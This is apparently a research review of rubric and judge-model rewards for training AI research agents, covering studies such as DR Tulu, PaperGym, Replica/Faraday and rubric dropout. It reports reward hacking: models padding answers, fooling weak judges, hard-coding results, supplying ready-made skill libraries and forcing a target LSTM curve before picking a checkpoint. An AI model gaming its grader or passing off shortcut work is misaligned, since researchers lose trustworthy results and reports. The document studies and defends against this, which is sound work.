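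The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training, with access to the criteria and a reference solution that the model in training did not have. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan for seven general faults, such as vagueness or needless cost, and gave credit only if it found none. The reward was the share of criteria that earned credit, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or had the wrong format. A plan that met six of the ten criteria would earn 0.6, or −0.4 if it was too long. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans had become much longer in early experiments.

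Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's to test whether the plans had really improved. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
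| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The preference was fairly consistent, but the average score rose only modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

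The result for meeting requirements is the most relevant to narrowing, because a plan that drops part of its goal should score badly on that measure. It suggests that a rubric reward can make a model keep more closely to what a researcher asked for. But these goals state their requirements in detail, and human researchers had already decided what was worth studying, so a model could do well by following instructions without working out what a vague question means.

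For medicine and the other fields, Goel and colleagues used three leading models as judges. They report relative gains of 12% to 22% in the abstract, but in the results section they report gains of 10% to 15% for the trained models over the original. The model trained on medical goals also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, where it beat the model trained on preprints. So habits learned from one field's rubrics can spread to other fields, and link 2 requires narrowing to spread in the same way. But the judges' verdicts are noisy evidence. On the machine-learning goals, the judges agreed only modestly with the human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30).

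Nobody carried out any of the plans. In medicine, the reason to use rubrics is that a model can't learn by trial and error on patients. A reader can notice that a plan lacks a control group, but often can't tell that a measure will fail on real data. Low feasibility could also cause problems in practice, since Si and colleagues found that their more complicated ideas probably crashed more often.

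A reward for plans doesn't cover what an agent does after its first plan fails, and this gap matters more for narrowing. The reward can't teach an agent to stay with its question when experiments go badly, as they did for the TabPFN agent.

### Criteria that repeat the question

If a criterion only restates the goal, a plan can meet it by restating the goal too. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model check how many criteria it could infer from the question alone. The model could infer 31% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set. PaperGym lowers this share to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. PaperGym's rubrics cover the experiments as well as the method.

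Training then uses each rubric in two stages. In the first, the model learns to make the same predictions without the rubric as it makes when it can see the rubric. In the second, GRPO rewards complete plans that satisfy the criteria. Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6 after both stages, and to 35.9 after GRPO alone. To test the data separately, the PaperGym researchers trained two copies of a smaller model in the same way, one on PaperGym and one on another rubric collection. A judge model chose the PaperGym copy's plan as the best in 58% of comparisons, the other copy's in 28% and the untrained model's in 14%. Models did all of this judging, with no expert study like Goel and colleagues'.

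PaperGym guards against gaming by leaving out criteria that the question already gives away, which could make narrowing harder to catch. For example, if the goal says that the method must need no manual work, a criterion repeating that requirement counts as leaked, but it would also catch a plan that quietly drops the requirement. Without such criteria, a model earns less reward by paraphrasing the question, but it may also earn less by answering all of it. PaperGym doesn't measure this trade-off. In one of its tests, a small model trained only on criteria based on the question did slightly better than one trained only on criteria based on the reference answer, which suggests that question-based criteria are worth having. A developer could keep the leaked criteria but give credit only when the plan explains how it will meet them.

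In a small example from PaperGym, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer some questions on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, because it judged the information it had found insufficient. Each refusal scored 0. The model averaged 66, while the other general-purpose models scored between 73 and 80. A rubric that lists what an answer should contain gives no credit for a good reason not to answer. Training with verifiers that had a similar flaw led models to stop saying "I don't know".

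### Rubrics that change during training

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train most open models of this type with RLVR on short questions that have one correct answer. They reject this as a substitute for the real task because people's questions are often under-specified and leave room for different ideas of what makes a good answer. This is close to the argument that training teaches agents to narrow open questions, except that here the developers, not the agents, chose the narrower task.

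The DR Tulu results are consistent with this view but don't isolate the effect of RLVR. Two agents trained mainly on short answers, Search-R1 and ASearcher, averaged 15 and 10 on four benchmarks of long reports, while DR Tulu averaged 65.6. But the models differ in much more than their reward, and the older ones don't produce citations, which count heavily in one benchmark's score. DR Tulu's supervised fine-tuning provides a more controlled comparison. Removing the long reports from the training data greatly reduced performance on long reports, while removing the short questions hardly affected it. In the RL stage, training only on long reports still raised the average on short questions from 58.0 to 61.3. Training on reports seems to improve short answers more than training on short answers improves reports.

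DR Tulu's rubrics change along with the model:

1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes some initial criteria from the results. These stay in place throughout.
2. At each step, the model in training writes several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds criteria for good points that the rubric had missed and for bad habits that have appeared. When reports copied their sources word for word to improve their citation scores, for example, a new criterion could penalise copying.
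3. A judge model scores every report against the criteria.
4. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps those with the largest spread of scores.

RL with these rubrics raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Changing the rubrics accounts for only a small part of this gain. Training with the initial criteria alone came within about 2 points, although the gap widened during training. In a shorter experiment that started from 54.7, a single general rubric for all questions reached only 54.8, while criteria based on a web search reached 56.7. Grounding the criteria in outside sources seems to matter at least as much as changing them.

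Changing rubrics can discourage narrowing only if some reports avoid it. Suppose four reports on the personality question all rely on word counts. GPT-4.1 might not propose a criterion that asks for evidence from behaviour, since it looks for differences between the reports. If it did, all four reports would score 0 and the fourth step would delete the criterion. Keeping the criterion wouldn't help, because the model learns nothing under GRPO when all the scores are equal. If one of the four reports had included such evidence, it would score 1 and the criterion would probably survive.

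The benchmarks also grade reports with rubrics, mostly written or checked by people. A model trained to satisfy rubrics may score higher on these benchmarks without its reports seeming better to a researcher who reads them.

### Is a rubric just another narrow question?

A rubric replaces "write a good plan" with "satisfy these ten criteria", so the rubric's author, rather than the agent, chooses what stands in for a good plan. The advantage is that the stand-in is written down and other people can criticise it. Experts in Goel and colleagues' study rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. But operationalising a question also means revising a stand-in that fails, and nobody is likely to revisit thousands of model-written rubrics by hand.

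Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, take the approach to its extreme by rewarding open-ended writing with programs that check for keywords from a reference answer, in the same order, and for properties such as length and formatting. If the reference uses "weights", "direction" and "cosine", and a response contains only the last two, that part of the response scores 2/3. These checks are hardly more sophisticated than counting formal words, yet training on them raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five benchmarks of general requests from 9.6 to 31.1, compared with 28.3 when a judge model with a checklist provided the reward. A crude proxy for quality can evidently teach a model useful things while the model is still weak. This method would be much harder to use for open research, because an unanswered question has no reference answer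 to take keywords from.

Most of the problems appear when training runs longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between fooling the judge and satisfying an incomplete rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, then used a panel of three leading models to check which criteria its answers really met.

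With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, a growing share of the model's new credit was undeserved. Early in training on medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. One recurring error, which Mahmoud and colleagues call concept substitution, is accepting a related idea in place of the one the criterion names. In the worked example, a judge might accept a count of cautious words as a test of cautious behaviour. The narrow plan would then earn full marks despite the fidelity criterion.

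Training with a stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. When the panel used the rubrics to compare medical answers, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

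Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happens because 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewards an answer for containing something. Listing the facts that should appear is much easier than listing every way an answer could be wrong or irrelevant. Narrowing is hard to penalise for the same reason, since an agent could answer any of countless smaller questions instead. However, a rubric that rewards completeness could also discourage narrowing, because an answer has to cover more to get full marks. The experiments show models padding their answers, which is different from answering a smaller question.

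*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) comes closer to the problem of ill-defined questions. Its 169 tasks push a model towards a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, so an honest answer has to acknowledge a conflict or a gap. The benchmark tests whether rubrics written by language models score the honest answer higher than one designed to exploit the rubric. On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, even the best rubric writer had a failure rate of 36%, while rubrics that followed the benchmark's own list of permitted claims never failed. Because of that selection, the 36% doesn't estimate how often ordinary rubrics fail, but it does show that a model writing a rubric can wrongly assume that a definite answer exists, just as a model answering the question can.

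### Do people agree that the answers got worse?

Models also made the judgements that revealed these gaps, so the trained answers might be better than the panel rated them. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. That check doesn't cover the verdicts the panel gave without a rubric, the ones that favoured the original model.

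The direct evidence from people is more favourable to rubrics. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of science answers in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a human reader preferred the rubric-trained model's answer in 72 cases and the base model's in 6. In the 72 cases where both the reader and the rubric judge picked a clear winner, they agreed on 69. But the reader could see the titles of the criteria, which may have encouraged agreement. The base model also hadn't been trained as an assistant, so it had a lot of room for improvement, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model that already answered questions well.

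The experts in Goel and colleagues' study also favoured the trained model, and the way it was trained may explain why. The frozen judge's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger judge no longer rated the plans as improving. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They had also limited the length of plans, which prevented the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. Their study shows that training with a rubric can improve plans, but the improvement seems to stop fairly early.

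None of these studies had people who hadn't seen the rubric rate answers from several stages of the same training run, so it is still unclear how far rubric scores differ from human judgement.

### Making rubrics harder to game

Hiding the rubric from the agent, as the Replica environment also does, stops it from copying the criteria. The agent can still learn to game the grading over a long training run, because the reward gradually reveals which answers the judge scores highly. Goel and colleagues' model never saw its rubrics, and its scores still drifted away from the stronger judge's.

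Writing separate criteria for each question also helps. When Goel and colleagues graded only for general faults, without the goal-specific criteria, a smaller model met 20.9% of the criteria in their tests instead of 29.7%. But Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics were also specific to each prompt, so this isn't a complete defence either.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, suggest removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, then earns a reward only some of the time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are still graded on the same criteria, so GRPO can compare them fairly. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's scores from a stronger judge that was not used in training.

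| Criteria removed at each step | Medical: best score | Medical: average late in training | Science: best score | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On the science questions, the version with 50% dropout fell 16.4 points from its best score by the end of this comparison, while the version without dropout fell 21.5. A developer who can occasionally run a stronger judge might gain more by stopping training at the peak.

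Yang and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad ones. On the medical questions, this scored 27.0, slightly worse than changing nothing. They suspect that it focuses training on the criteria the model is already learning to exploit. DR Tulu similarly keeps the added criteria with the largest spread, yet it improved over a long training run, possibly because it keeps writing new criteria, including penalties for tricks that have just appeared. Nobody seems to have tested the two features separately.

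Other methods look for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. *Rubricon* (2026) asks a language model for the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. In the worked example, the plan to count words is such an answer for the first four criteria, and seeing it might prompt the rubric's author to add the fifth. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before RL and could be combined with dropout.

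People still choose criteria better than models do. In *RubricBench* (2026), judge models performed about 26% better with human-written rubrics than with their own, and the gap was similar for weak and strong judges. The models could apply good criteria but were poor at working out which ones mattered, so a rubric written by a model similar to the agent may well overlook the same things the agent does. Even expert criteria don't prevent gaming. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which used criteria written by physicians, the share of criteria that one judge accepted and another rejected rose from 27.5% before rubric training to between 44% and 46% after it.

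None of these studies measured whether rubric training makes an agent more or less likely to narrow its question. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on vague research goals, using rubrics that are identical except that one includes a criterion for fidelity to the goal. Experts who hadn't seen either rubric would then read each plan and write down the question it would answer. If the criterion worked, the questions they wrote for the model trained with it should be closer to the original goals. If it only taught the model to claim that it was answering the whole question, the judge's scores would rise, but the experts' questions would be just as narrow.

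## Grading whole research attempts, by judge models and by experts

A grader has to assess the whole attempt, including the code and the log, and not just the plan, to reward an agent for staying with its question when experiments go badly. Falck and colleagues used a judge model to grade whole attempts, and their agent, Faraday, learned to replicate published results better than much larger models, at least by that judge's scores. The study bears on link 2 because the training tasks had no verifier and left many decisions to the agent. But they didn't train a second agent on the same tasks with a verifier, so we can't tell from the study what difference the type of reward makes. Experts could also grade whole attempts, but they are expensive and often disagree.

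### Replica and its judge

Falck and colleagues at Inherent, which developed Faraday, built Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, a model removed one results figure from a paper. The agent gets the rest of the paper and the figure's caption, and has one hour and a seventh of a GPU to regenerate the figure by running the experiment. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

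Many of the original experiments are far too large for this budget, so the agent has to run a smaller version and explain in a write-up what it changed. Some narrowing is therefore part of the task, and the judge assesses whether the smaller experiment still tests the paper's claim. An agent could reasonably cut the number of training runs from ten to three, for example, but it shouldn't leave out the method the paper is about. These goals are still much less open than the personality question, because the paper already specifies the claim and the measures.

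Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without access to the missing figure. The judge, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, gets this rubric, the original figure, the agent's code and the full log. The judge has ten minutes and can rerun the code. It scores the attempt from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, and the reward is the average of the five scores. The agent never sees the rubric. The table calculates this average for two attempts with invented scores.

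| Dimension | What the judge assesses | Attempt with a hard-coded result | Faithful but rough attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | Does the figure resemble the original? | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Claim reproduction | Does it support the paper's claim? | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Implementation fidelity | Did the agent run the experiment the paper describes? | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Experimental effort | Did it make good use of its time and compute? | 0.5 | 0.7 |
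| Scientific integrity | Did it follow the rules and avoid cheating? | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Reward** | | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The faithful attempt earns much more here. But implementation fidelity is only a fifth of the reward, so an agent could in principle run the wrong experiment and still earn 0.8.

Some rubrics take marks off for a poor choice of measure. In the rubric for a figure about how hallucinations emerge while a model learns facts, an agent gets only half marks for implementation if it uses accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination and doesn't measure the model's confidence. A similar criterion could have caught the word count in the Personas run. But the rubric's writer could work out the right measure from the paper, which isn't possible for a question nobody has answered yet.

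### How Faraday learns from the score

Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model trained from Qwen3.6-27B. It plans the research and delegates all the coding to Codex, which runs a far larger model. Each GRPO step used ten tasks with eight attempts at each, and training ran to step 659.

From step 491, Falck and colleagues averaged three scores from the judge for each attempt. They also had the judge divide the credit among the agent's turns. If turn k contains n_k tokens and gets weight u_k, the weights satisfy

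Σ u_k · n_k = Σ n_k

so the total size of the update stays the same. Suppose an attempt has three turns of 100, 300 and 100 tokens, and the judge considers the first twice as important as the others. The weights are then about 1.67, 0.83 and 0.83. If the attempt did worse than its group, with an advantage of −1, each token in the first turn gets −1.67 and the rest get −0.83.

Assigning credit to each turn separately could help with narrowing that happens gradually. Attempts in this stage of training averaged about 50 turns. If an agent decides to hard-code a result in turn 12, uniform credit penalises that turn no more than the harmless turns around it. A judge that weights each turn can put most of the penalty on turn 12, provided it recognises that the attempt went wrong there. Falck and colleagues didn't check the weights against human judgement, but training collapsed after about 50 steps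 when they removed the weights.

### Two shortcuts that Faraday avoided

One task comes from the paper on Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves programs it writes as reusable skills. The missing figure shows whether skills learned during exploration help with new crafting tasks. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a ready-made library that already contained skills for solving the target tasks. An agent with this library should progress quickly, so the figure might look right, but the experiment no longer tests whether learned skills transfer, only whether the agent can use a solution it was given. Faraday had the agent acquire its own skills in a separate phase, then tested them on the new tasks.

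A second task comes from a figure in a 2002 paper on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, an older type of network for processing sequences. The figure shows networks that have learned to produce a regular on-off signal. Training failed at first for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. Faraday's coding agent started to build the network by hand instead, but Faraday stopped the agent and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5 pushed its network towards the signal with specially chosen starting weights and extra loss terms, then selected a checkpoint with the desired result. This may show that an LSTM can produce the signal, but the paper claimed that an LSTM can learn to produce it.

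In both cases the baseline replaced a question about learning with an easier one about performance. Whether this counts as substitution depends partly on the write-up, because an agent that clearly disclosed using the ready-made library would have done incomplete work without misrepresenting it. The LSTM case resembles Trehan and Chopra's project in which Claude Code dropped the planned tree search when training was too slow, but here a trained agent refused a similar shortcut from its own coding tool.

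Falck and colleagues picked these cases from the tasks where Faraday beat the other agents by the widest margins. On average over the training tasks, Faraday leads on effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity. It only about matches Claude on implementation fidelity and integrity, the dimensions on which a hard-coded library should lose the most. Training may therefore have made a small model about as faithful as Claude, but not more so.

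### Faraday against larger models

The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would lead on about a third of the tasks. On the test tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The untrained Qwen model scored lowest even though it also had Codex as a tool, so the improvement came from training and not simply from combining two models.

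The 73% is weak evidence of a general skill, because training had gone through each of those tasks about 27 times. The 60% is more informative, but the same judge that had rewarded Faraday throughout training also graded the test, so Faraday had a chance to learn what this judge scores highly that the other two agents didn't have. GPT-5.5 was the judge, one of the competitors and the model behind Faraday's coding tool. If it gives higher scores to work from its own model family, that could have helped Faraday against Claude, but it would not easily explain Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5.

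Falck and colleagues tested whether better instructions could achieve the same result as RL. In each of 24 rounds, GPT-5.5 attempted ten tasks eight times each, and Claude rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt using the judge's feedback. The final prompt includes a rule against hand-engineering an answer when training fails. It also includes a complaint that agents submit with more than 40 of their 60 minutes unused, much as the Personas and TabPFN agents left budget unused. The new prompt barely raised the score, which suggests that unclear instructions aren't the only cause of the shortcuts. But the comparison favours RL, which had about 52,700 attempts to learn from, while the prompt optimiser had 1,920. Falck and colleagues also didn't optimise the prompt for Claude, the stronger competitor.

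Human experts ranked the agents' attempts blind, but Falck and colleagues used only attempts where the judge had already scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both competitors. The experts also placed Faraday above both in 29 of 41 rankings (71%). They therefore confirmed many of the judge's clearest verdicts, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which agent people would prefer on average.

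To test whether Faraday could innovate, the researchers had Claude invent 20 variants of existing tasks. The judge, which nobody validated on these tasks, scored Faraday above GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. Half of the variants changed the original paper's claim, usually by reversing it. In one, the new claim is that a correction step in the training algorithm Adam is unnecessary, although the paper found that it matters. An honest experiment would probably contradict the new claim, so a high score might mean that the agent reported the contradiction carefully or that it produced a false result.

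The people who wrote four of the original papers gave more useful comments, because they know their questions as well as Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers knew theirs. They praised parts of Faraday's work, including a "nice and clever toy task design". But one commented that "the problem selected is probably too easy", so even an agent trained to scale experiments down faithfully sometimes narrows them too much.

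Falck and colleagues suggest that judging an attempt in hindsight may give agents less incentive to hack the reward than a verifier fixed in advance. Their experiment can't test this, because Claude and GPT-5.5 differ from Faraday in far more than their reward. Replica would allow a fairer comparison, because a program could measure how close each regenerated curve is to the original, and a second copy of Qwen could train on that score. The program would give the top score to a perfect copy of the curve, however the agent produced it.

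### How often judges and experts agree

Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one expert ranks four attempts A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. They agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

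For this study, 19 experts produced 76 rankings of six attempts each. Falck and colleagues also tested a simpler judge that used the same model but one general prompt for all tasks. The last column of the table converts τ into the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order.

| Graders | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simple judge, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
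| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and an expert | 0.19 | About 60% |
| Simple judge and an expert | 0.15 | About 58% |

The rubric judge is much more consistent than the experts, but that doesn't show its grades are correct, since a judge that ranked attempts by length would be perfectly consistent.

A rough calculation suggests that many of the judge's errors are systematic. It assumes that each pair of attempts has one correct order and that experts make independent mistakes. Two experts who agree on 65% of pairs would then each be right about 77% of the time, and a judge that agrees with them on 60% would be right about 67% of the time. If the judge made fresh random errors on each run, two runs would agree on only about 56% of pairs, but they agreed on 83%. The judge therefore seems to repeat most of its mistakes, and averaging three scores can't remove a mistake that appears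 in all three.

The figures may understate normal agreement, since Falck and colleagues chose ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly. When the judges ranked a pair in opposite orders, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which wasn't significantly more than half (p = 0.109). This is weak evidence that experts prefer the rubric judge's rankings to the simple judge's. The rubric judge's advantage in consistency is clearer, since three of its scores were about as reliable as eight from the simple judge.

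The same rankings included attempts from four stages of Faraday's training, so they could show whether experts also preferred attempts from later stages, a question the rubric studies left open. Falck and colleagues used the rankings only to compare the judges.

### Noise in conference review

Low agreement between experts is normal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' agreement averaged a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the results, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A second committee would have rejected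 about half of the accepted papers.

The last two figures are consistent because the conference rejects most papers. If the two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and disagree on 25, then each rejects about 12 or 13 of the 25 papers the other accepts.

Reviews can still be used as a reward despite this kind of noise. If half of the variation in scores is subjective, averaging four independent reviews reduces that share to 20%. In the model with two readings of a prompt, random errors weaken the push towards the better reading but don't reverse it. Preferences that reviewers share are more dangerous, because averaging doesn't remove them. If most reviewers prefer a neat answer to a narrow question over a messy answer to a broad one, training on their average score would teach agents to narrow open questions.

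Reviewers may also fail to notice that an agent has changed the question. NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that many reviewers are given papers outside their expertise. A reviewer who reads only the paper would probably miss a hard-coded skill library unless the agent mentioned it. That is a good reason to give graders the code and the log, but reading those takes much longer. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each review took days of expert time.

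### What expert reward would cost

Falck and colleagues paid £150 for each ranking of three or six attempts, which is £50 or £25 per attempt. Training used 80 attempts per step for 659 steps, or 52,720 in total. The table is this report's own calculation from these figures, and it assumes that writing a rubric would cost the same as a ranking.

| Use of experts | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
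| Grade every attempt, three per ranking | About 17,570 rankings | About £2.6 million |
| Grade every attempt, six per ranking | About 8,790 rankings | About £1.3 million |
| Write a rubric for each training task | 242 rubrics | About £36,000 |
| Check the judge, as Falck and colleagues did | 117 rankings | About £18,000 |
| Audit a random 1% of attempts, six per ranking | 88 rankings | About £13,000 |

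Bonuses for experts who completed several tasks would raise the cost by up to about a fifth. GRPO also compares eight attempts at a time, so experts would need to rank longer or overlapping lists. Having four experts grade each attempt would quadruple the cost.

A large AI company could afford a few million pounds, but the delay might be a bigger problem. If experts took one day to grade each step, 659 steps would take almost two years. Replica's attempts last only an hour, and an agent that worked for six days, like those in the shadow evaluations, would produce far more for an expert to read.

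The cheaper ways to use experts address different weaknesses. Experts who write the grading criteria can include a requirement that a model would overlook. Comparing a judge model's grades with experts' grades before training can show whether they agree at all, but it can't reveal tricks that the agent learns later. Regular expert audits could catch those tricks, especially if the experts recorded which question each attempt answered. Auditing 1% of attempts would cover about 527, enough to notice a shortcut that appears in a tenth of them, though perhaps not one confined to a few tasks.

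### Training on recorded judgements

Experts can also rate a fixed set of examples once, and a model can learn to predict their ratings, so the experts don't have to rate anything more during training. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with research ideas in *TIGER*. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas on a scale from −2 to 2, with five ideas for each of 400 requests that people had submitted to an online service. A separate reward model learned each researcher's ratings and then scored a smaller model's ideas during RL.

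The reward models predicted which of two ideas their own researcher preferred 77% and 80% of the time. Each was also about 75% accurate for the other researcher. But a reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings was right only 54% and 46% of the time, so a model's ratings can be a poor substitute for an expert's. The comparison isn't quite even, because the reward models trained on AI ratings also used a literature review.

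The two researchers then compared the trained models' ideas with GPT-4.1's. One researcher preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of 30 cases, and the other preferred it in 17. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten, and 17 or more about three times in ten. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, so these results are little evidence that the training produced better ideas.

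An example from the paper suggests that a learned model of taste can reward narrowing without any verifier. The model being trained was asked for ideas on creating environments in which language models learn to use tools. Before RL, it proposed environments that change over time and involve several agents. After RL on a reward model of Haiku's taste, it proposed comparing explicit and implicit rules for how an environment changes, to see which makes agents more robust. The reward model's score rose from 3.27 to 4.64. The second idea is easier to test but covers much less of the request. This is a single example, and the reward also penalised ideas that would be hard to carry out or evaluate. Still, grading that favours clear, feasible experiments may reward checkable questions, as a programmatic verifier does.

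Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used the research community's citations instead of individual experts' judgments. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and used GRPO to train judge models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The most accurate judge was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. Its accuracy also rose from 76.8% to 88.5% on a related task it hadn't trained on, predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores.

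This is RLVR, since a program can check which paper has more citations. The researchers used citations as a proxy for potential impact, gave reasons for the choice, tested it against other measures and acknowledged its weaknesses, so the narrowing counts as operationalisation. Gong and colleagues object that citations depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues tested for some of these effects by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member, and the judge's improvement persisted.

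A smaller version of the judge then supplied the reward for training another model to propose research ideas. The judge compared each idea in a group with every other, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so an idea that beat two of three others earned 0.67. Three leading models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5% of the time. But training with a judge that had not learned from citation data already achieved 73%, so those data account for only a modest part of the gain. No people graded the ideas or tested them in experiments.

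Gong and colleagues used journal rankings instead. They reduced published social-science articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, and trained models to predict which of four tiers each article's journal belonged to. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, excluding ties, and 25% for guessing.

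The comparison doesn't show that the model judges research better than editors do, because the journals had accepted complete papers with methods and results, while the editors saw only the pitches. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings. The 48 editors and board members barely agreed on the exact tier (a kappa of 0.047) but agreed better on the order (an alpha of 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses). This is another reason to ask experts for rankings instead of grades.

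Training by imitation worked much better than RL in this study. A model trained directly on the tier labels reached 59.2%, while one that wrote out its reasoning and was rewarded for correct tiers reached 40.3%. The study tested a single RL set-up in one field, but the result suggests that RL isn't always the best way to learn a judgement, even when there is a label to check it against.

Gong and colleagues propose letting the model decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to people. The models' accuracy averaged 94.6% across eight fields on the tenth of cases where they were most confident. A filter for research agents would also need to examine the code and results, since a pitch can't show whether the agent answered its question. A developer could send experts the attempts on which a judge's repeated scores differ most. But Falck and colleagues' judge seems to repeat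 most of its mistakes, so the experts would also need to grade some attempts chosen at random.
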